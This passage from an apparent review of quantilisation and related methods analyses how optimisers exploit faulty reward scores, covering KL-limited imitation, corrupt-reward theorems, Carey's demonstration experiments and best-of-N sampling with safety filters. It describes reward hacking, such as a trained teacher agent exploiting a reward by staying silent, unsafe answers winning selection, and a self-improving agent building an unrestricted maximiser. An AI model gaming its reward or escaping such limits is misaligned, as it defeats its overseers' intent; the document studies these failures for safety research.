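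One objection is that a very good predictor of people may leave a quantiliser little to choose from. Suppose the predictor is 99.9% certain that the owner would go to the kitchen. The kitchen then makes up at least 99% of the quantiliser's top 10%, however badly it scores, so the agent does little more than imitate her. To pick something else reliably, the agent would have to keep only the top 0.1% or less, which raises the limit on expected hidden harm to at least 1,000 times that of imitating her. The other options in that 0.1% may also reflect the predictor's mistakes more than anything the owner might do.

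One reply is that people often pass over a plan because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it bad. The designers could therefore get a wider distribution by combining predictions of what the owner would do under many slightly different conditions, for example if she read the options in another order or had just thought of a random word. But the variations have to be irrelevant to the decision. Changing the temperature of the room would produce more varied choices about wearing a jacket, but some would be wrong for the actual temperature.

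### A learned imitation of a safe person

Even if the owner would never do anything disastrous, an imperfect imitation of her might. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined this problem for a close relative of quantilisation that is standard in training language models. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the trained model maximises

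average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the choices that the new policy makes. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats.

A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction p of the base distribution never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/p, so its KL divergence from that distribution is at most log(1/p). For p = 1/22,000, that is about 10 nats. A 10-nat limit alone is much looser, because it restricts only the average log of the multiplier. If an action has a base probability of one in ten billion, this quantiliser takes it at most about once in 450,000 runs, while an agent with only the 10-nat limit can take it 46% of the time.

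Limiting only the total probability that the agent may move is weaker still. Cohen and colleagues show that the agent then moves the full amount allowed to the actions with the highest expected reward. With a limit of 5%, the probability of an exploit could rise from one in a billion under the base policy to 5%, even if the base policy copied the trusted person perfectly.

Their main result concerns a base policy that is a Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable account of how the person might behave, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates on what she does. The argument runs as follows:

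1. Take any program that has predicted the person well so far, and some simple event that has never happened, such as the first snowfall in the robot's lifetime.
2. Add an instruction to behave as predicted until that event, and to pursue maximum reward afterwards.
3. The altered program fits all the data equally well, because the event has never happened. If it is longer by Δ bits, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
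4. The imitator therefore always considers it possible that the person will start to maximise reward after the event, and an agent can exploit this possibility at a KL cost that depends on Δ.

This penalty doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the trouble self-driving car developers have with road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

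Taylor's bound still holds here, but it limits the agent's expected hidden cost relative to the imitator's, which may be higher than the person's. How much this matters depends on how strictly the agent selects. Suppose the added instruction takes 100 bits and the imitator gives the switch only the minimum weight. A single choice from the top 0.1% makes the switch at most 1,000 times as likely, a gain of about 10 bits, so the switch remains extremely improbable. But an agent that chooses from the top 10% at every step can gain 3.3 bits each time, reaching 100 bits in about 30 steps.

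Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model released in 2023. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but further silence used little. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time.

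A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral was trained on contained a teacher who kept answering with silence. Another language model judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% of those with the 20-nat agent. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can push an imitator into simple behaviour that the imitated people would hardly ever show. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't explicitly Bayesian and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward it earns.

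As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks for help with the remaining probability.

| | Kitchen | Hall | Shower | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the owner | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second model of the owner | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
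| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If the plausible models include the correct one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A quantiliser sampling from the imitator would therefore take any action with at most 1/p times the person's probability. Requests for help also become rare over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues think a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might leave out the model that matters.

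### How much optimisation a quantiliser allows

Some critics argue that a quantiliser is just a maximiser in disguise. They claim that one that keeps the top fraction p scores about as well as a perfect maximiser that has to specify its plan in

log₂(1/p) bits

give or take a constant. A top fraction of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. The argument has two halves:

- If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, any plan that takes n bits to describe has a share of at least about 2^−n. A quantiliser with a top fraction of that size therefore does at least as well as the best such plan.
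- Suppose a fixed program generates a long list of plans that resemble random draws from the base distribution. One of the first 2^n or so will very probably be in the top 2^−n. A maximiser can pick out that plan by giving its position in the list, which takes about n bits.

On this view, quantilisation inherits all the doubts about making a powerful system safe by restricting its output.

The equivalence between a quantiliser and a limited maximiser depends on the base distribution. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed half the time. A quantiliser that keeps the top 25% of their attempts makes coffee reliably. It corresponds to a maximiser that can choose only two bits, which serve as the random seed for an imitation of a person. The maximiser can't do much harm by choosing those bits if nearly everything people do with the joystick is harmless.

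The argument also compares only scores. A maximiser that picks from a fixed list always makes the same choice, so an adversary who knows the list can put all the hidden cost on that choice. The quantiliser picks at random, which limits the expected cost to 1/p times the average under the base distribution. Bits of selection are more useful as a measure of risk, since each extra bit doubles this limit. With 0.1% of states corrupt, the theorem's threshold keeps about 3.2% of the states, which is only about five bits.

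*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilising agent has no special reason to preserve quantilisation when it improves itself or builds other agents. If the base distribution came from people who write optimisation software professionally, the 1/p bound would do little to stop the agent from building an unrestricted maximiser.

### Setting the threshold

The designers need to know q to use the formula δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). In the house with 1,000 rooms, suppose they allow for either one or forty corrupt rooms, and that the corrupt rooms are the worst ones and all show a reward of 1.

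| Designers allow for | Threshold δ | Regret per step if 1 room is corrupt | Regret per step if 40 rooms are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 corrupt room | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 40 corrupt rooms | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The agent loses about 0.06 per step from too much caution and about 0.30 from too little, so it is better to overestimate q. But a higher threshold always raises the average observed reward, so designers who use that average to adjust the threshold will be tempted to set it too high. *Embedded Agency* describes the level of risk in a quantiliser as a knob that seems to improve performance until a "(possibly sudden) failure".

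Such a failure can occur if the best sound options aren't good enough. Suppose 100 of 10,000 options are exploits, which score between 0.9 and 1 but are worth nothing, and the rest have correct scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. The top 10% have an average score of 0.78 and an average true value of 0.69. The top 1% have an average score of 0.95 and a true value of zero, because they are all exploits. A rule that accepts every option within 10% of the best score avoids mediocre options but is even more exposed to this failure. The 2017 formula also fails here, because with 1% of options corrupt it gives a threshold of 0.9, which only the exploits reach. The theorem still holds, since an environment with no sound option above 0.8 isn't easy, but the formula doesn't warn the agent that this condition has failed.

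One proposed remedy is to cap the score at a level that people know how to reach safely. Someone who wants a single paperclip can cap the reward at one paperclip and leave wire and simple tools within reach. In the example, with a cap of 0.7, about 1,240 sound options would score the same as the 100 exploits, and a random choice among them all would pick an exploit about 7% of the time. This works if people are right that a safe way to reach the cap exists and that there are many other safe ways.

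An agent that knows q can also set its threshold, δ, from the readings. The proof of the 2017 theorem guarantees a reward of δ × (1 − q/L) for every δ, where L is the number of states on the agent's list. Once the agent has visited all the states, it can count L for each δ and pick the δ with the highest guarantee, without assuming that the environment is easy. With q = 100 in the example above, the guarantee is zero at a threshold of 0.9 and highest at about 0.73, where it is 0.65. This is a deduction from the proof, not a published result. It covers only the simple agent, which can stay in any state, and the agent still needs to know q.

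### Hidden benefits

Taylor's guarantee fails if the score can leave out benefits as well as harms, but Carey extended the analysis to such cases. If no option has a hidden benefit of more than c, and the average hidden cost under the base distribution is at most k, a quantiliser's true performance is on average at least

(its average score) − k/p − c × (1 − p)/p

The last term is new, and accounts for the possibility that the quantiliser keeps the harmful options and discards the beneficial ones. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and k = 0.005, the best guarantee without hidden benefits was 0.90, at p = 10%. Allowing a hidden benefit of 0.05 lowers the guarantee at p = 10% to 0.45, less than the 0.495 from pure imitation. The best choice is then p = 33%, with a guarantee of 0.72.

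Carey found that other methods do better under other assumptions. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. In the same example, if hidden harm is at most 0.3, the option with the highest score is worth at least 0.7. If both harms and benefits are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

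One answer to this objection is that if a quantiliser gave up a benefit people valued, they could notice, switch it off and correct the score. But they wouldn't notice the loss of a benefit they didn't know about. Large hidden benefits are hard to rule out for a system with wide-ranging effects, and easier to rule out for a narrow task where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

The guarantee for corrupt reward MDPs is less vulnerable to hidden benefits. A reading that is too low is a hidden benefit, but the proof limits the number of corrupt states rather than the average error. A fault that hides a good room therefore counts as one of the q faults the proof allows and can't offset a bad room elsewhere.

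### Catastrophic states

Rewards in the 2017 model lie between 0 and 1, so an agent in a corrupt state can do no worse than earn nothing. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent has up to about a 3% chance of settling in one. That risk may be acceptable if the robot would only waste its time in the shower, but not if it would flood the building.

The proof extends to larger harms. Suppose the true reward in corrupt states is −H instead of 0, while sound states are as good as before. If x is the share of corrupt states, repeating the calculation puts the best threshold at 1 − √((1 + H) × x) and the bound on regret at 2√((1 + H) × x) − x. For x = 0.1%, this gives:

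| True reward in a corrupt state | Best threshold δ | Largest chance of settling in a corrupt state | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| −9 | 0.90 | 1% | 0.20 |
| −99 | 0.68 | 0.32% | 0.63 |
| −999 | 0 | 0.1% | 2.00 |

In the last row, the threshold has fallen to zero and the agent chooses without regard to reward. Quantilisation can make a disaster less likely by selecting less strictly, but never less likely than it is under the base distribution. A base distribution modelled on how careful people behave is therefore far more useful than a uniform one.

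Choosing repeatedly adds to the danger. An agent that picked a new room every day would have the same average reward as one that chose once and stayed, but after 30 days its chance of having entered the shower would be 60% instead of 3%. If a single visit can do permanent damage, the agent should choose once and stay in that room.

Even an agent that draws only once must first visit every state to make the list it draws from. The assumption that no state is a trap guarantees that the agent can leave any state, but a visit could still do damage. The bound on long-run regret per step does not account for damage that happens only once.

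A quantiliser that instead samples complete plans from human behaviour doesn't need this tour if it can reliably predict the plans' results, because it can then score them before it acts. Cross-checking can also help the agent avoid the most dangerous states, provided that it can learn about them from enough other states and knows which actions lead to them.

### Combining the two remedies

An agent may have enough vantage points to establish the true reward of most states, but not all. Everitt and colleagues suggested combining quantilisation with imperfect forms of decoupled feedback, but left open whether this would give a stronger bound. Part of the answer follows directly from their assumptions, although it isn't one of their theorems.

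Suppose cross-checking certifies the true reward of all but m states, the environment is easy, and no state is known to be safe. In the worst case, the m uncertified states are the m best. In an easy environment, the best certified state is then still worth at least 1 − m/|S|, and no policy earns more than 1 per step, so an agent that goes to the best certified state and stays there has a regret of at most

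m/|S|

The quantilising agent's bound is roughly 2√(q/|S|). With 1,000 states and one of them corrupt, the certified choice has the better bound if at most 62 states are uncertified. With ten corrupt states, that limit rises to about 190, but each certified state may then need 21 vantage points. If some states are safe, the number of risky states replaces |S| in both bounds.

The certified choice also can't land the agent in a disaster by bad luck, as quantilising can, because the agent knows the true reward of the state it picks.

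If many states are uncertified, the agent can compare the two methods and use the better one. Suppose the best 400 of the 1,000 rooms are uncertified, and at most one room is corrupt. The best certified room is worth 0.6. If the agent instead picks at random among the 32 uncertified rooms with observed rewards of at least 0.969, it earns at least 0.969 × 31/32, or about 0.94 per step on average. Cross-checking can improve this by exposing corrupt states, which leaves fewer that can mislead the agent.

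All of this relies on the certificates being correct. Suppose the sensors work and the agent certifies all 1,000 rooms, but the person evaluating them gives the ten worst rooms a reward of 1 by mistake. An agent that picks the best certified room may go to one of those ten and lose nearly 1 per step. An agent that picks at random among the rooms certified at 0.9 or more has a 9% chance of choosing a bad one and loses about 0.14 per step on average. Random choice is worth keeping even after a complete cross-check if the evaluator may be wrong about a few rooms. If the only possible errors are sensor faults within the limit q, random choice just lowers the agent's reward.

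## What have experiments shown?

Only two sets of experiments, from 2017 and 2019, tested quantilisation itself. In both, quantilising agents earned more true reward than agents that maximised their observed reward. However, some of the 2017 results conflict with how the agent was defined, and in 2019 plain imitation did better than quantilisation in two of three tasks. Later experiments with language models tested related methods, namely best-of-N sampling and more restrained versions of it.

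### A grid with one corrupt tile

Everitt and colleagues illustrated their theorems with a grid of 25 tiles. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. An empty tile gives a reward of 0.1 and walking into a wall gives 0. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. They used three layouts, with one, two and four goal tiles. Each goal tile has a true and observed reward of 0.9.

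The experiments compared a Q-learning agent that took a random action 10% of the time, a softmax Q-learning agent, and the δ-quantilising agent at three thresholds. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step and its standard deviation across runs. The last row is calculated from the quantilising agent's definition.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
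|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 ± 0.00004 | 0.031 ± 0.005 | 0.009 ± 0.0001 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 ± 0.00006 | 0.074 ± 0.0005 | 0.111 ± 0.0006 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Quantilising, by definition | 0.45 ± 0.45 | 0.60 ± 0.42 | 0.72 ± 0.36 |

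The last row is the same for all three thresholds (δ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) because no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent's list therefore contains only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile in each case. With k goal tiles, the agent should settle on a goal k times out of k + 1 and earn 0.9 × k/(k + 1) on average.

With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to the calculated values. Each run is nearly all or nothing, because the agent settles on one tile and stays there, so even an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.04. Five of the six results are within two standard errors of the calculated value, and the sixth, 0.504, is just over two below it.

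With one goal tile, the results at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 are far too low. By definition, the agent should choose between the goal tile and the corrupt tile with equal probability. The published averages show how far it departed from that. Observed and true rewards differ only on the corrupt tile, by exactly 1, so the average observed reward minus the average true reward is the share of steps the agent spent there.

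| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 91% | 89% | 91% |
| Softmax Q-learning | 64% | 60% | 55% |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 46% | 34% | 18% |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 81% | 31% | 26% |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 93% | 44% | 15% |
| Quantilising, by definition | 50% | 33% | 20% |

At δ = 0.8 with one goal, the quantilising agent spent more time on the corrupt tile than Q-learning did. This would almost never happen over 100 runs if the agent chose between the two tiles on its list with equal probability. The result at δ = 0.2 is closer to the calculation but also odd, because the average observed reward was 0.838, while both tiles on the agent's list have an observed reward of at least 0.9. The agent must therefore have spent about an eighth of its time on tiles it should never have chosen.

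Everitt and colleagues do not explain these results. The shortfall grew with the threshold, even though the threshold should have made no difference, so the program they ran probably did not match the simple definition exactly. Until someone repeats the experiment, the one-goal results are weak evidence for or against quantilisation.

The theorem for the simple agent does not cover these grids because they are not easy environments in the paper's sense. In an easy environment, at least half of the tiles have a true reward of 0.5 or more, but even the layout with four goals has only four such tiles out of 25. The threshold of 0.8 still comes from the theorem's formula, which gives 1 − √(1/25), and the corresponding bound on regret would be 0.36 per step. With one goal tile, even an agent that followed the definition perfectly would lose 0.45.

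The guarantee of δ × (1 − q/L), where L is the number of tiles on the list, applies here. With one corrupt tile, one goal and δ = 0.8, it is 0.8 × ½ = 0.4, about eight times what the agent earned. A correct implementation would almost certainly not have fallen so far short in 100 runs.

The comparison with Q-learning also understates how much observed reward quantilisation gives up. Both agents averaged an observed reward of around 0.92 with two or four goals, but the Q-learning agent's average was no higher because it never stopped taking random actions, which took it off the corrupt tile. If it had stopped exploring after it learned the rewards, its observed reward would have approached 1.

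### Imitating the best demonstrations

Carey tested quantilisation on three more complicated tasks, using recordings of people as the base distribution. In each task, the agent's score differs from the performance the designer wants.

| Task | Desired performance | Score given to the agent | What an agent trained on the score did | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley to the finish line as fast as possible | Distance to the right at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
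| Hopper | Keep a one-legged robot up and moving forward | Average forward lean of the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Earn points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points alone | Trapped the ball, which kept bouncing there and earning points | 380 |

The scores in the first two tasks make some sense. Leaning forward was correlated with good performance in the human recordings of Hopper, and it stopped indicating good performance only when an agent pursued it for its own sake.

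To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked the recordings by score, kept a top fraction of them, and trained a neural network to copy the actions they contained. The fractions ranged from 50% down to 1%. The two baselines were an imitator trained on all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent trained on the score. Carey trained the networks with five random seeds and published the scores as charts, without a table of averages.

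In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agent earned a high score but performed badly, and the quantilisers performed better. In Hopper, the quantiliser with a top fraction of 1% also did substantially better than the imitator, but the other quantilisers hardly improved on the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. According to the paper's abstract, quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the detailed results support this only for the reinforcement learning agents.

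The results across tasks are also the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Taylor's guarantee holds only if the score leaves out nothing but harms. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets this condition, because its hidden term is always a penalty. In the other two, the score can be too low as well as too high. Yet quantilisation worked best in Hopper and showed no clear trend in Video Pinball as the top fraction shrank.

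Carey offers two general reasons why results may fall short of the guarantee in practice. The agent has only a sample from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the behaviour it is meant to copy. The amount of data may also matter. The top 1% of the Hopper recordings is about 38 recordings, but the top 1% of the pinball games is only four games, which is very little for a network that has to play from screen images.

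In Hopper, the trained agent also didn't make the random choice that the theory requires. At each joint it carried out the average of the movements its network predicted, which blended the best demonstrations instead of picking one. If half of them bend a joint one way and half the other, the average leaves it still, which perhaps no demonstrator did. Taylor's bound doesn't cover actions that have zero probability under the base distribution. So Hopper, the clearest success in these experiments, is better evidence for discarding poor demonstrations than for choosing at random.

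These tasks support one of quantilisation's main ideas, that selecting among things people do avoids tricks people rarely use. However, pure imitation has the same advantage. To show that quantilisation adds something to imitation, an experiment needs a score that is good enough to improve on the average demonstration but faulty enough to mislead an optimiser. Only Hopper with a small top fraction clearly met both conditions.

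### Best-of-N sampling

There is much more evidence from language models on best-of-N sampling, a rule similar to quantilisation. A language model generates N answers, and the rule returns the one with the highest score. The language model serves as the base distribution, and the scores come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good people would find an answer.

The program can't return an answer it hasn't drawn, so if D(y) is the probability that a single draw gives the answer y,

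probability of returning y ≤ 1 − (1 − D(y))^N ≤ N × D(y)

This N-fold limit is exactly that of a quantiliser with a top fraction of p = 1/N.

A 10% quantiliser and best-of-10 sampling still choose differently. The quantiliser never returns an answer from outside the top 10%. Best-of-10 does so whenever none of its ten draws comes from the top 10%, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Best-of-10 is therefore slightly less selective than the quantiliser with the same limit. More importantly, users of best-of-N sampling often treat N as a measure of effort and raise it when more computation is available, which also loosens the limit.

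Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what this does to true quality. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its root-mean-square error ε on answers drawn from the base distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case regret of best-of-N sampling has two parts, apart from constants and logarithms:

C/N + √N × ε

The coverage C measures how hard it is to find good answers by sampling. If the ideal behaviour is to give one particular answer, and the base model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. As N grows, the draws are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates, which increases the second.

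The limit on probabilities explains the square root. A squared error is never negative, so Taylor's bound still holds when squared error is used as the hidden cost. The average squared error of the returned answer is then at most N × ε², and its average error is at most the square root of that, √N × ε. With ε = 0.05, the bound on the average error is 0.05 for a single draw, 0.2 for N = 16 and 0.5 for N = 100. At N = 400 it reaches 1, and the reward model's accuracy on typical answers no longer guarantees anything about the returned answer.

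Huang and colleagues also prove that regret does increase in proportion to √N in some cases, apart from logarithmic factors, so this growth isn't just the result of a loose bound. The designers could look for the N that balances the two terms, but it depends on C and ε, which they usually don't know and which vary from question to question. Even with the ideal N, worst-case regret shrinks only like ε^(2/3) when C is held fixed, while the best possible method achieves regret proportional to ε. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller would therefore reduce the regret of best-of-N sampling by a factor of about 100, compared with 1,000 for the best method.

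Best-of-N sampling does better under a stricter coverage condition, which requires that no answer be more than a fixed number of times as likely under the ideal behaviour as under the base model. With a well-chosen N, it then achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

### A limit that does not grow with N

Huang and colleagues propose a randomised alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the amount of computation from the strength of selection. It multiplies the base probability of each answer by

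w = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The designers choose β, and the program sets the cut-off λ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cut-off have no chance, and above it the factor rises in a straight line with the score. To sample from this distribution, the program works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of answers and use their scores to estimate λ.
2. Work out M, the largest factor that any possible score could have.
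3. Go through a batch of answers one at a time, accept each with probability w/M, and return the first one accepted.

More draws make the estimate of λ more accurate and make it less likely that every answer is rejected, but they don't make the selection stricter. For a fixed β, regret has an upper bound that does not increase with N.

This rule is closely related to quantilisation, since both choose at random and limit how many times more likely any answer can become. They differ in how they distribute the extra probability. Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and no answer can become more than ten times as likely.

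| Rule | Which answers it can return | How the factor changes with the score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantiliser | Top 10% | 10 throughout | 0.95 |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.02 | Top 20% | Rises evenly from 0 to 10 | 0.93 |
| Best-of-10 | All | Rises steeply towards 10 at the top | 0.91 |

The quantiliser has the highest average score, as it must by Taylor's optimality theorem. Pessimistic sampling is designed for a different case, where the designers know roughly how large the reward model's squared error is. It penalises the average squared factor instead of the largest one. Huang and colleagues did not test a quantiliser, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

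In the experiments, small language models answered school mathematics questions (GSM8K), harder mathematics questions (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU). The true reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters scored the answers. The table shows results for one base model, Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy from the base model alone.

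| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

On GSM8K, best-of-N sampling with the smallest reward model improved accuracy at small values of N, but accuracy then declined as N grew, while the predicted reward kept rising. At N = 8,192, choosing the best answer was less accurate than taking the first one. Pessimistic sampling avoided the decline. With the two larger reward models, best-of-N sampling worked well even at N = 8,192, so a large N does harm only if the reward model is inaccurate enough.

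Pessimistic sampling had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, including those on MMLU. But many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 or 6 on MMLU. The comparison also used the best value of β for pessimistic sampling, but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N sampling. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because each answer is either right or wrong. The stricter form of coverage is then no stricter than the ordinary one, and best-of-N sampling is close to optimal if N is well chosen.

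### Why the largest errors matter most

The average error of a score is a poor guide to what happens at the very top of the ranking, which depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, or bell curve.

Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Each answer's score is its true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an answer that scores above 10 is nearly always good, because a good answer needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10, which is about 15,000 times rarer. Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so that an error exceeds any large number x with probability 1/x³. Errors above 9 then have a probability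 of 1/729 and errors above 10 a probability of 1/1,000, so only 58% of the answers that score above 10 are good, and only 51% of those that score above 100. The most extreme scores therefore reflect luck, and best-of-N sampling with a very large N does no better than choosing at random.

Selection becomes harmful if bad answers have larger errors than good ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, August 2026) studied this for a system with a safety filter. The program draws N answers, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest predicted reward. In the paper's toy problem, each draw belongs to one of three groups.

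| Group | Share of draws | Filter's decision | True reward | Standard deviation of scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Accepts | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe but accepted | 1% | Accepts | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | Rejects | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With a single draw, the program returned an unsafe answer in 2.3% of the cases where the filter accepted anything. With 8,192 draws, that share rose to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from about 0.786 to 0.200, the value of an unsafe answer.

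On average, 8,192 draws include about 3,195 safe answers and 82 unsafe ones that pass the filter. The highest-scoring safe answer has an error of about 3.5 standard deviations, so it scores 0.8 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. The highest-scoring unsafe answer has an error of only about 2.4 standard deviations, but the standard deviation for unsafe answers is five times as large, so it scores 0.2 + 2.4 × 1 = 2.6. About one unsafe answer in ten scores above 1.5, so at least one of the 82 almost certainly outscores every safe answer.

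The errors in both groups are normally distributed here, so neither distribution is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Wachi and colleagues use "heavier tail" for the wider of the two. They prove that the chance of returning an unsafe answer goes to 1 if a score threshold can rise with N so that the expected number of safe answers above it goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe answers above it goes to infinity. A wider normal distribution of errors for unsafe answers is enough to meet this condition, however rare those answers are.

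Changes to the toy problem confirmed this explanation. When both groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate of unsafe selections fell to zero by N = 32, and the true reward approached 0.8. When the unsafe group had a standard deviation of 0.6, 69.7% of selections were unsafe at N = 8,192. When a program picked at random among the accepted answers, the rate of unsafe selections stayed near its starting value for every N.

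The program can still return an unsafe answer when its filter and reward model are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, in which the unsafe one has a small probability ε and the root-mean-square errors of both the filter and the reward model are proportional to √ε. The program returns the unsafe answer if any of its N draws produces it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in 1,000, this probability is 63% at N = 1,000 and 99% at about N = 4,600. The N-fold limit still holds, but it is no longer useful once N reaches 1/ε.

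Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of pessimistic sampling on the answers the filter had accepted. With β = 1, it returned an unsafe answer in 1.5% to 2.4% of cases for every N they tried, and the true reward stayed near 0.79. A smaller β makes the selection stricter, and at N = 8,192 the unsafe rate rose to 4.2% for β = 0.1 and 15.2% for β = 0.02.

They did not test a quantiliser, but we can work out how one would behave in this toy problem from the two error distributions. If it kept the top 10% of accepted answers, it would return an unsafe one about 5% of the time. If it kept the top 1%, it would do so about 34% of the time. A quantiliser can therefore also select too strictly, but more computation alone doesn't cause this, because neither figure depends on how many answers the program can draw.

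### A filter and a reward model in practice

The toy problem was designed with a fivefold difference in error size, and the effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. They used Llama Guard 3 as the filter and Beaver as the reward model. They then used a separate classifier to determine which accepted answers were actually unsafe.

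The share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. A selection is unsafe either because no accepted answer is safe or because an unsafe answer outscores all the safe ones. At N = 256, the first case accounted for only 1.6% of selections and the second for 11.7%. With more draws, the accepted answers nearly always included a safe one, but an unsafe one scored highest more often. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, the share also rose, but by less, from 12.1% to 14.8%.

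Replacing the reward model with Skywork, a newer one, reversed the trend. The share of unsafe selections fell to 6.8% at N = 256, although the answers, the filter and the safety labels were the same. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers, so stricter selection helped. Another language model assigned the safety labels, so some may be wrong, and Wachi and colleagues do not treat them as ground truth. These figures would also exclude any unsafe answer that both the filter and the labelling model missed.

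Pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers at a rate closer to that of a random choice among accepted answers than best-of-N sampling did. This was an advantage with the Beaver reward model, but with Skywork, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N sampling. Pessimistic sampling limits how much the reward model can affect which answer is selected, whether that model is good or bad.
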